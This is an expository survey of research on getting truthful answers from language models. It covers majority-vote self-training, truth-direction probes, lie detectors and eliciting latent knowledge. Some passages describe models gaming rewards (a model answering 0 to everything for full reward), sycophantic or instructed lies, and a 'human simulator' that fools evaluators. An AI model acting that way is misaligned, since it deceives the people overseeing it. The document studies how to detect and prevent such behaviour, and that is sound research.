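He and colleagues analyse what this does to the answers to one question. Suppose the leading answer has probability p, and training maximizes the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best solution multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). If β is 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, though real training moves only part of the way each time. They prove that the probability approaches 100% if the same answer stays in the lead and every update strengthens it. This holds whether or not the answer is right, so the starting point determines the outcome, as in the earlier examples of gradient descent.

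Taking more samples will not correct a wrong favourite. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can go wrong. The model may favour a wrong answer, or a small sample may fail to reflect which answer it favours. For a question with two possible answers, they show that the second kind of error has a probability of at most

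e^(−2m(r − 1/2)²),

where m is the number of samples and r is the chance that each one is right. With 200 samples, a model that is right 60% of the time elects the wrong answer at most 1.8% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, it elects the wrong answer at least 98.2% of the time. Both votes look equally decisive, so Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can generally detect the first kind of error without outside information.

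### Gains, hidden losses and collapse

Majority-vote training can nevertheless produce large gains. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 52.9% to 89.1%. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, the Llama model stayed at 0%, but Qwen3-4B rose from 1.8% to 33.3%, so a low initial score does not rule out improvement. This is possibly because a correct answer can win with a small share of the vote if the wrong answers are scattered, like the testimony of the 30% witnesses.

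Lin and colleagues also followed individual problems, using three models and two benchmarks. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. Accuracy fell on 21.6% that they could initially solve, and they learned only 0.7% from scratch. The losses were concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy fell on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, although gains on other problems hid this in the overall score. On the problems this model ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the final third of training. Winning slightly more than half of the early votes did not protect these answers, because the vote could switch to a wrong answer and stay there.

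Training on a single problem usually strengthened the answer the model already preferred. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, with a reward based on confidence instead of a vote, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

Longer training on many problems can fail. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems and found that using majority votes as labels worked as well as using correct labels at first. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. Their most stable settings only delayed this until about step 1,000. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that the method will help as long as the vote is more accurate than a single answer in every round, but this can stop being true as the model changes.

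In an extreme example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained by majority vote on science questions was, after 846 steps, giving 0 as its final answer to completely different problems. In one response, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but still gave 0 as its final answer. All the sampled answers agreed, so the model received the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also found that performance declined sharply under majority-vote training, but remained stable in a version that used votes across rephrased questions. Rephrasing makes it harder for a model to earn reward by exploiting a question's wording, but a mistake that persists across the rephrased versions is still rewarded.

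In He and colleagues' experiments, training sets of up to 128 problems caused no collapse over 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more did. The model also improved on other benchmarks after training on 32 problems whose initial majority answers were nearly all wrong. It became more confident in its wrong answers to those problems, so the improvement must have come from something other than correct labels.

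### Wrong labels that cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Training applies the combined updates from many questions to the same parameters. In the paper's measurements, a question's own update caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A single wrong label therefore has little effect, and errors matter mainly if they push the parameters in the same direction.

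They prove a simple version of this for random errors. If each reward is right with probability r, the average update is 2r − 1 times the update from correct rewards. The factor 2r − 1 is the quantity w from the model of raters. It is positive when the rewards are better than chance. When they are worse than chance, it is negative, and training on average moves the model in the opposite direction from correct rewards.

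To test the effect of shared errors, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct rewards, either at random or by a rule based on the length of the response. They estimated how closely the direction of the resulting update matched that of the correct update. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and −1 means opposite. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

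| Source of the rewards | Wrong rewards | Match with the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random reversals | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Reversals by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Random reversals | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Reversals by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

At an error rate of about 31%, the rewards were still much better than chance, but the shared rule made the update point slightly away from the correct direction. Majority-vote errors behaved like random errors on all five models Wilson and colleagues examined.

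This can also help a model correct some wrong majorities. Of 66 hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Base initially got wrong by majority vote, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of training on other problems. That is about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would change. Training on correct labels still worked better, raising majority accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes.

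These results are more encouraging than Lin and colleagues' count of learned problems, but Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same problems they tested, whereas Wilson and colleagues tested new problems after a short training run. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to do worst when a model revisits the same questions or has a misconception that affects many of them. They also found that errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than random errors would.

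### Asking more models

An obvious way to try to correct for one model's correlated errors is to poll several models. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Consensus is Not Verification*, using five open-weight models and four sets of yes-or-no questions. They collected 25 answers per model and combined them by majority vote and four other rules, some of which used the models' stated confidence or their predictions of how other models would answer. No rule consistently beat a single answer, even though polling just one model required 25 times as many answers.

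The table compares the average accuracy of a model's single answers with the accuracy of the same model's majority vote. The BoolQ questions are factual, and the others come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems.

| Model | BoolQ: single | BoolQ: majority | Last Exam: single | Last Exam: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
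| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

If errors were independent, a majority vote of 25 answers, each 70% accurate, would be right about 98% of the time. But the votes barely differed from single answers because each model tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Raising the *temperature* from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes sampling more random, changed the majority answer in only 2.9% of cases.

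Different models also shared mistakes, giving the same wrong answer on 53% of the mathematics questions that several of them got wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed the models random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance. Shared knowledge cannot explain that agreement, so the models must share some biases.

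The tests used only 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 in each of the other sets, so they could have missed modest gains. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also go too far when they attribute the success of voting in mathematics to external checkers, since a majority vote uses none. Voting may work there simply because the most common answer is usually right. In their own data, it was wrong for only 4–26% of problems on the MATH benchmark, depending on the model.

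The models did much worse than guessing on Humanity's Last Exam, partly because its makers had selected questions that earlier models got wrong. Reversing the models' answers would have made most of the answers right on that test but wrong on BoolQ, and nobody could have told from the votes alone which test was which.

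## Assuming that truth has a direction in a model's activations

Voting uses only a model's answers. Researchers who can also read its activations often assume that true statements lie toward one end of a line in activation space and false statements toward the other, whatever the topic. They call this line a *truth direction*. If a model has one, researchers could find it with a probe on easy questions and use it to answer hard ones.

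The phrase assumes both that a single line separates true from false on every topic and that we know the line's orientation, meaning which end is "true". Once training has fixed a probe's weights, only two of the 2ⁿ ways to answer n questions remain: the answers those weights give and the reverse. For 1,000 questions, fixing the line therefore supplies 999 bits of information, and the orientation supplies one. Knowing only that some line gives the right answers supplies much less information than fixing the line, because by Cover's formula a probe with enough weights can produce almost any answers to a few hundred questions.

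### Choosing which end is true

Fry and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues, used the test answers to choose the orientation of their CCS probes. With the orientation chosen this way, a probe that guesses at random would average about 52% accuracy on 400 questions.

Choosing which end of the direction means "true" separately for each test set can also hide a reversal. Burns and colleagues report that probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. If such a probe had been right about reviews but systematically wrong about news topics, this scoring would have counted both as successes.

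Burns and colleagues also describe a way to choose which end is true without labels, although they did not use it in their evaluations. If the probe puts statements A and B at opposite ends, one must be true and the other false. "A and B" is then false and "A or B" is true, so where the probe puts these two statements shows which end is which.

This works because a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts. Let a, b and c be coherent credences in A, B and "A and B". Reversing the probe turns them into 1 − a, 1 − b and 1 − c. These obey the same rule only if c is at least as large as both a and b, so both orientations can pass only when all three credences are equal. For example, credences of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.15 pass, but their reversals, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.85, fail because 0.85 is larger than the other two. If the probe gives A and B both a credence of 1, or both a credence of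 0, the conjunction can't show which orientation is right.

The method also depends on the probe placing compound sentences on the same line as simple ones. A probe that responds to sentence length might put every conjunction at one end. Conjunctions of statements from opposite ends are all false, so normalising them by subtracting their average activation also removes the signal. Adding conjunctions of statements from the same end would help, because these are true at one end and false at the other. The mixed conjunctions should then fall on the same side as the false ones.

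Even when the method orients a line correctly, the line may track something other than truth. People who accept A and reject B also reject "A and B", whether or not their beliefs are true. If the line tracks a political party's opinions, conjunctions show which end of it represents the claims the party accepts.

### Where a truth direction could come from

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one way a truth direction could form. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, telling them apart helps a model predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer network on artificial text with this property. It first memorized individual facts, and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved its predictions. Experiments on pretrained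 language models supported this explanation.

Because this mechanism rewards a model for predicting text, it could put a popular misconception at the "true" end of the direction if the misconception usually appears among accurate statements.

### Transfer between topics

The main evidence for a common line is that probes trained on one topic often work on another. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested this with simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were more than 95% accurate at judging Spanish translations.

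A probe might transfer between datasets by detecting how probable a text is. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between probability and truth was 0.95 for the Spanish translations but −0.89 for their negations, since the familiar ending after "not" often makes the statement false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to separate probable text from improbable text, and these did worse than chance on datasets where improbable statements tended to be true. Probability alone therefore doesn't explain the transfer.

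They also tested whether the models use these directions. They shifted a model's activations along a direction and measured its preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" when labelling a Spanish translation. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse. One direction was the difference between the average activations of true and false statements about cities, including negated statements. On the 13-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for making true ones seem false. A probe trained by logistic regression on the same data classified the translations about as accurately, but its direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't mean that two probes have found the same thing.

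A direction's effect on the model's output is not a reliable test of whether it represents truth either. The difference between average activations for probable and improbable text scored 0.70 and 0.54 on this test, even though probes trained on that text were poor at classifying statements as true or false.

### Negated statements and a second direction

Negation caused the best-known failure of these probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA-30b with affirmative statements about animals, companies and other topics, then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes were less accurate than guessing. They then added the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements on another topic to the training data, but accuracy remained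 poor.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe may detect close association instead of truth. Paris and France are closely associated, and they appear together in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France".

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) uses two directions to describe truth in affirmative and negated sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) explains that one, a general direction, separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. The other, a polarity-dependent direction, also separates them in affirmative sentences but gives the opposite answers for negated ones.

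A simple model shows when a probe will fail. Call the general direction g and the polarity-dependent direction k. After centering, let a true affirmative statement have activation g + k and a false one −g − k. A true negated statement has activation g − k and a false one −g + k. A probe trained on the difference between true and false affirmative statements points along g + k. It gives a true negated statement a score of

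(g + k) · (g − k) = |g|² − |k|².

If g is longer than k, the score is positive and the probe works. If k is longer, the probe gets every negated statement wrong. If they have equal length, the probe cannot separate true from false negations.

Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B fit this account. Poulis and colleagues scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on negated versions. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers the general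 direction dominated, and the probes worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that Bürger and colleagues' two-direction picture describes a passing stage in the model's processing.

Whether a probe passes the negation test may also depend on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the model, not the probes. But beating chance is a weak standard, and they tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong, so probes on a later layer might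 have done better.

Training on both affirmative and negated sentences can remove the dependence on negation. Bürger and colleagues' probe learns the two directions separately. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), their probe needs labels for whether each statement is true and whether it is negated.

Contrast pairs could in theory do this without truth labels. If a statement is true, it has activation g + k and its negation has −g + k. The difference is 2g, so k cancels. But when Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on such pairs, accuracy was only 50–57%, despite a very low loss. One of their datasets had 550 negated statements, few enough that a probe with several thousand weights could fit almost any answers to them. Even with k removed, many other directions satisfy the loss.

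Bao and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple statements did better than chance on conjunctions and disjunctions. The orientation method needs probes to generalize in this way. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B answered 55% of trivia questions correctly. Among the answers that a probe judged true, about 80% of the total, 64% were correct.

### Harder questions, roles and lies

Research from 2026 has tested whether these directions hold for other kinds of question and in dishonest contexts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes in Llama-3.3-70B using statements about five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but not on some kinds of lying. The table includes some of these results, and results for Llama-3.1-8B from Poulis and colleagues.

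| Training data | Test data | AUROC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | Simple, negated and joined statements about cities | 0.96 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | below 0.65 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Whether two cities are both in a given country | How many of five cities are in a given country | 0.57 | Poulis and colleagues |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Lies that agree with the user | about 0.55 | Ying and colleagues |
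| Statements by a model told to be dishonest | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 | Ying and colleagues |

A probe trained directly on the five-city task scored 0.82, so the model's activations did contain information about the answers, but the direction learned from two cities captured little of it. Instructions also changed the direction. For simple statements about cities, asking the model whether the statement was correct made the probe's direction almost perpendicular to the one learned without the question.

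For the last row of the table, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted true statements as lies, because those statements broke the user's expectation. A probe trained on factual truth should score near 0 on this data if it tracks literal truth, and near 1 if it tracks honesty as defined here. Such probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably.

Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all their datasets together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that training on one kind of data often fails to find it. But they needed labels from all the kinds of data, including the lies, to find it. They also found five directions at right angles to one another that were each accurate across the datasets. These five might disagree on a new kind of question.

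Training after pretraining can also change the geometry. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

Role-play makes it less clear what a probe should detect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 responses and tested eight earlier probes. Many failed to identify the false answers, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing the character.

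They then tested three possible explanations by making each one conflict with truth:

- For probability, they gave examples that rewarded wrong answers, so that a false answer became more likely than a true one.
- For a character's beliefs, they described someone who privately believed a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it.
- For obedience, they asked for an answer in square brackets and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets.

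Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts that included answers conflicting with instructions, passed all three. The eight earlier probes were all linear and differed mainly in their training data. This suggests that researchers can remove a misleading feature from a probe once they think to separate it from truth in the labelled examples.

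### A consistent direction that does not track truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also raise an objection that would hold even if probes handled negation perfectly. A supervised probe learns to predict the labels, and people can label only statements whose truth they are confident about. On such statements, "true" nearly coincides with "commonly believed" and "found in textbooks". A probe could learn either of those properties instead of truth and still be accurate on the test set. The difference would appear on questions people cannot answer, which are the ones the probe is for.

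Training without labels avoids this restriction but leaves more candidates. Suppose a probe gives each statement x the probability that x is true and commonly believed, and gives its negation the probability that x is false or not commonly believed. These two probabilities always sum to 1, so the probe passes every negation check. It would also pass further logical checks if it computed its probabilities for compound statements from its probabilities for independent basic ones.

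Such a feature can also be linear. It can help predict text too, as Farquhar and colleagues noted about the beliefs of different groups. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that tracking truth can also help predict text, and they treat whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

Their critics concede much of this point. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot separate truth from common belief, and Bao and colleagues say their probes probably detect the overlap between the two. The experiments with characters have a similar limit, because Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and they drop questions the assistant gets wrong. The truth and the assistant's usual answer therefore always match in their data.

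### Testing the assumption without labels

A truth direction can identify the true world only if the model has worked out the answers to the questions of interest. The model must also represent those answers along the line that the probe found on other questions, with the same end meaning "true". When truth and another feature disagree on the questions of interest, the position along the line must follow truth.

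A developer can look for some failures without labels. The reversed probes in early layers would tend to give a statement and its negation the same answer, so a negation check would catch them. The developer can also change which character the prompt assigns to the model. Whether the Earth orbits the Sun doesn't depend on who is speaking, so a probe that changes its answer when only the character changes is not tracking the fact.

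Comparing the directions of two probes seems promising, but it does not avoid the need for labels. Ying and colleagues measure the similarity of directions w₁ and w₂ as

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √[(w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)],

where Σ describes how the activations vary and covary in the test data. This gives little weight to directions along which the activations barely change. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between them. Calculating Σ requires no labels, but w₂ comes from a probe trained on labelled examples of the task where the developer wants to use w₁.

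The checks on negation and characters can reject a line but cannot confirm that it tracks truth, because a line that tracks common belief could pass both. To tell whether a line tracks truth or common belief, someone needs a statement about which they know common belief is wrong.

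## Fixing the answer with a few known labels

An *anchor* is a statement whose truth value, called its label, somebody knows from a source other than the consistency checks. Requiring a model to get an anchor right rules out every world that contradicts its label. A few anchors can settle a long list of closely connected statements. But no number of anchors can distinguish the truth from a rival set of answers that agrees with it on every question anybody can label.

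### What one label settles

In the ball example, suppose we learn whether C, "the ball is yellow and wooden", is true. If C is true, only one world remains, and A and B must also be true. If C is false, three worlds remain, and the ball may be yellow plastic, red wood or red plastic. Training can use the label by adding (c − 1)² to the loss if C is true, or c² if it is false. The new loss is zero only at the worlds that fit the label, so if C is false, the three remaining worlds still tie.

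An anchor affects other statements only through the rules that connect it to them. If the ball is not yellow, "yellow and wooden" must be false, but the ball may or may not be wooden.

Questions that split the worlds evenly are usually more useful. Asking about the color and then the material always identifies the ball in two questions. Asking about C first identifies it in one question if the ball is yellow and wooden but may take three otherwise, and the average is 2.25 if the four worlds are equally likely.

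For example, a list might contain six statements: "yellow", "wooden", "yellow or wooden but not both", and a rewording of each. A statement and its rewording are both true or both false, so the number of true statements in each of these three pairs is even. It is also even among "yellow", "wooden" and "yellow or wooden but not both", where it is always zero or two. Rules of this kind are *parity checks*. None of these four follows from the others, so each halves the number of possible assignments, from 64 down to 4. One anchor then leaves two assignments, and a second leaves one, unless it is a rewording of the first. Of the 15 possible pairs of anchors, 12 leave only one assignment. Six unrelated statements would need six anchors, because knowing five of them does not determine the sixth.

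The table gives how many anchors are always enough for several of the earlier lists, if a person can choose each anchor after seeing the previous answers.

| Statements and checks | Worlds | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three statements about the ball | 4 | 2 |
| Four options, exactly one correct | 4 | 3 |
| Ten statements, each implying the next | 11 | 4 |
| Ten comparisons that must rank five responses | 120 | 7 |
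| Ten questions with their negations | 1,024 | 10 |

In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of the worlds, so singling out one of W worlds takes at least log₂ W anchors. The multiple-choice question needs more than that because each anchor tests only one option. For the chain of ten statements, a person can label the middle statement first and then keep halving the remaining range. If they had to choose all the anchors in advance, they would need all ten, because neighbouring worlds differ in only one statement.

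### Choosing which labels to collect

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) studies the same problem for networks that read symbols from images. It uses labels to rule out reasoning shortcuts, in which a network obeys the rules but misreads its inputs.

In the main example, a network has four outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The rules require the outputs to stand for four different digits, the first and last digits to add up to 3, and the middle two to add up to 3. Eight assignments fit these rules. If a person reveals that the first output stands for 0, the last must stand for 3, and only (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3) remain. A label for either middle output then shows which of the two is correct. A label for the last output would add no information, because the first label and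 the rules already determine it.

Takemura and colleagues prove general bounds on the number of labels needed. If each label can take r values, m labels can distinguish at most rᵐ assignments. Picking out one of W remaining assignments therefore takes at least log_r W labels, rounded up, in the worst case. Labelling every output on which the assignments disagree is always enough. In the example, the lower bound is two labels and the upper bound is four.

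The structure of the rules determines where a problem falls in this range. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Three assignments fit: (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). They differ on every output, so one label identifies the right assignment. The four-digit example needs two labels because its rules fall into two groups that share no outputs.

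Finding the best labels can be computationally hard. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether the rules leave only the correct assignment is *coNP-complete*. A second assignment that fits the rules is easy to check once found, but proving that none exists is as hard as proving that an arbitrary logical formula has no solution. Counting the remaining assignments is as hard as counting a formula's solutions. Choosing the smallest sufficient set of labels is NP-hard when the labels come from a fixed list and one item on the list can label several outputs.

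They also tested a simple repair method on eight benchmark tasks. It repeatedly finds a shortcut and labels one output that the shortcut gets wrong. One or two labels were enough for each of four tasks with handwritten digits or arithmetic, but a driving task needed 21, one for every output. The method failed on two tasks, including one with only eight outputs. Labelling all eight must leave a single assignment, so the failure on that task presumably came from the way they ran the method.

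Each of these labels fixes the meaning of an output for every image. But a label for one factual question constrains the answers to other questions only if a logical rule or a further assumption connects them.

### Naming groups that are already separate

Unlabelled data can supply such a connection if they divide the questions into the right groups. In 1995, Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover studied a learner with unlimited unlabelled examples from two classes. They assumed that these examples reveal how each class is distributed, so labels are needed only to identify which class is which. They proved that the learner's error falls exponentially toward the lowest achievable level as the number of labels grows.

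As a simplified case, suppose a method has sorted statements into two groups, one 90% true and the other 90% false. A person labels m randomly chosen statements, where m is odd, and each label counts as a vote for which group is the "true" one. A single vote is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of five 0.9% of the time, and a majority of nine about 0.09% of the time. Deciding which end of a truth direction means "true" is the same kind of problem and takes one bit.

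The labels cannot correct a method that has divided the examples by the wrong feature. If it sorts film reviews by an irrelevant word, as in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with "Banana" and "Shed", about half the labels in each group will be "positive". This shows that the grouping is useless, but adding more labels will not make it separate positive reviews from negative ones. A developer must use the labels to choose among different divisions.

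### How many random labels it takes

Suppose a developer has K false candidates to exclude. A candidate is any way of answering all the questions, such as one political party's opinions or the answers of a particular probe. Let d be the fraction of labelable questions on which a candidate disagrees with the truth. One randomly chosen anchor fails to expose it with probability 1 − d, so it survives m independent anchors with probability

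(1 − d)ᵐ ≤ e^(−dm).

If every false candidate disagrees with the truth on at least a fraction d of these questions, the chance that any of them survives is at most K e^(−dm). To make this no greater than δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ ln(K/δ)/d.

With 1,000 false candidates, d = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 99 labels. The table shows how the number changes, with δ still at 0.05.

| Disagreement with the truth (d) | 10 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
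|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 20 | 34 |
| 10% | 53 | 99 | 168 |
| 1% | 530 | 990 | 1,681 |
| 0.1% | 5,298 | 9,903 | 16,811 |

In this table, multiplying the number of candidates by a thousand increases the number of labels needed by less than 90%, while dividing d by ten increases it tenfold. A very flexible method can still have too many candidates. With 10,000 questions and 1,024 dimensions, for example, a linear probe could produce more than 2⁴⁷⁰⁰ sets of answers. If d is 0.1, the formula puts the number of labels needed at more than 32,000, over three times the number of questions.

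The derivation assumes that the candidates are fixed before the labelling starts and that every label is correct. If 1% of labels are wrong, the true answers match all 99 labels only 37% of the time. A developer would then have to collect more labels and choose the candidate that disagrees with the fewest of them.

### Does it matter how many rivals truth has?

Farquhar and colleagues doubted Burns's suggestion that people could list all of a model's truth-like features and pick the right one. Burns expected the list to be short because a model would have little reason to work out what, say, Bill Gates thinks about every question. In 2022, Burns estimated that the choice would take one to three bits but thought even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, might be manageable.

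Under the formula, the number of rivals seems to matter less than this dispute implies. If each is wrong on at least 10% of the labelable questions, 1,024 rivals require about 99 labels and a million require 168. A single rival that agrees with the truth on all those questions is a much bigger problem, because no number of labels can rule it out.

Burns hoped to supply the remaining bits without labels, by checking how confident each feature is on questions that no person can answer. A feature that tracks human opinion should give a probability near one half, while a feature that tracks the beliefs of a superhuman model should be confident. The test relies on people always being uncertain about what they do not know, so a feature that tracks the opinion of an overconfident group would pass it. The test would also wrongly reject a feature that tracks the model's beliefs if the model was rightly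 uncertain.

Farquhar and colleagues see a difficulty with using labels. They point out that labels record what people think is true, but the aim is to find what the model knows, and nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling that.

### A rival that labels cannot expose

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after various actions, then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must have information about the tampering, even if the video looks normal.

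The developers therefore train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Training could produce a *direct translator*, which converts the system's information into answers, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Both give the right answer in every labelled case, so they have the same loss. They disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people.

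Suppose there are 1,000 cases, and people can label 900 of them correctly. Tampering would fool them in 40 of the other 100. The human simulator would be wrong in those 40 cases but would match all 900 labels. In the formula, d is zero, so the human simulator survives any number of anchors with probability 1. If people instead mislabel 9 of the 900 cases, the labels favor the human simulator, which still matches all 900, while the direct translator matches only 891.

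*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves formal versions of both points. It calls the rival an *evaluation simulator*, because the labels may come from an instrument or a program instead of a person. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that is optimal under the evaluator's feedback simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator is perfect during training but makes mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, provided the training method does not favor one model over another when they perform equally well.

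Friedl and colleagues also separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it reports what the model considers most probable. Labels reward truthfulness, so a model that honestly reports a false belief gets a worse score. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable model with enough information. Labels don't penalize honesty in such a model, but it could still learn to simulate the evaluator.

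The result about perfect evaluators shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. Real training starts from a pretrained network and reaches some solutions more easily than others, even when they fit the labels equally well. Whether it favours direct translation is partly an empirical question.

Researchers have also looked for ways to make training favour the direct translator. Some proposals would reject a reporter if developers could easily adapt it to predict people's judgements. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample, a human simulator deliberately scrambled so that nobody can adapt it to anything else. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the system's information, even the scrambled simulator may be simpler than the direct translator.

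### Probes on models that learned to give wrong answers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested which solution a probe finds when the labels fit both the truth and one particular alternative. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high.

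The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where "the correct answer" and "what the model will output" are the same, so the labels fit both equally well. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two differ. In the middle layers, the probes usually still found the correct answer, but the results were less predictable in later layers.

Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovered:

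(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The scores are AUROC. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the methods were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The table gives the results of that test, along with results for two methods trained on unlabelled questions of every kind.

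| Method | Training questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | All questions | 36% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

CCS and PCA used labels only to choose the orientation. They did much worse when their training data included Bob's prompts, perhaps because the model's wrong answers to those prompts gave them another consistent feature to find. Choosing questions the model was known to answer reliably helped these methods, even though they did not learn from the individual answers.

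Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's output was untrustworthy. They recorded probe scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions whose pattern of scores was unusual. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, without using any examples of Bob's errors.

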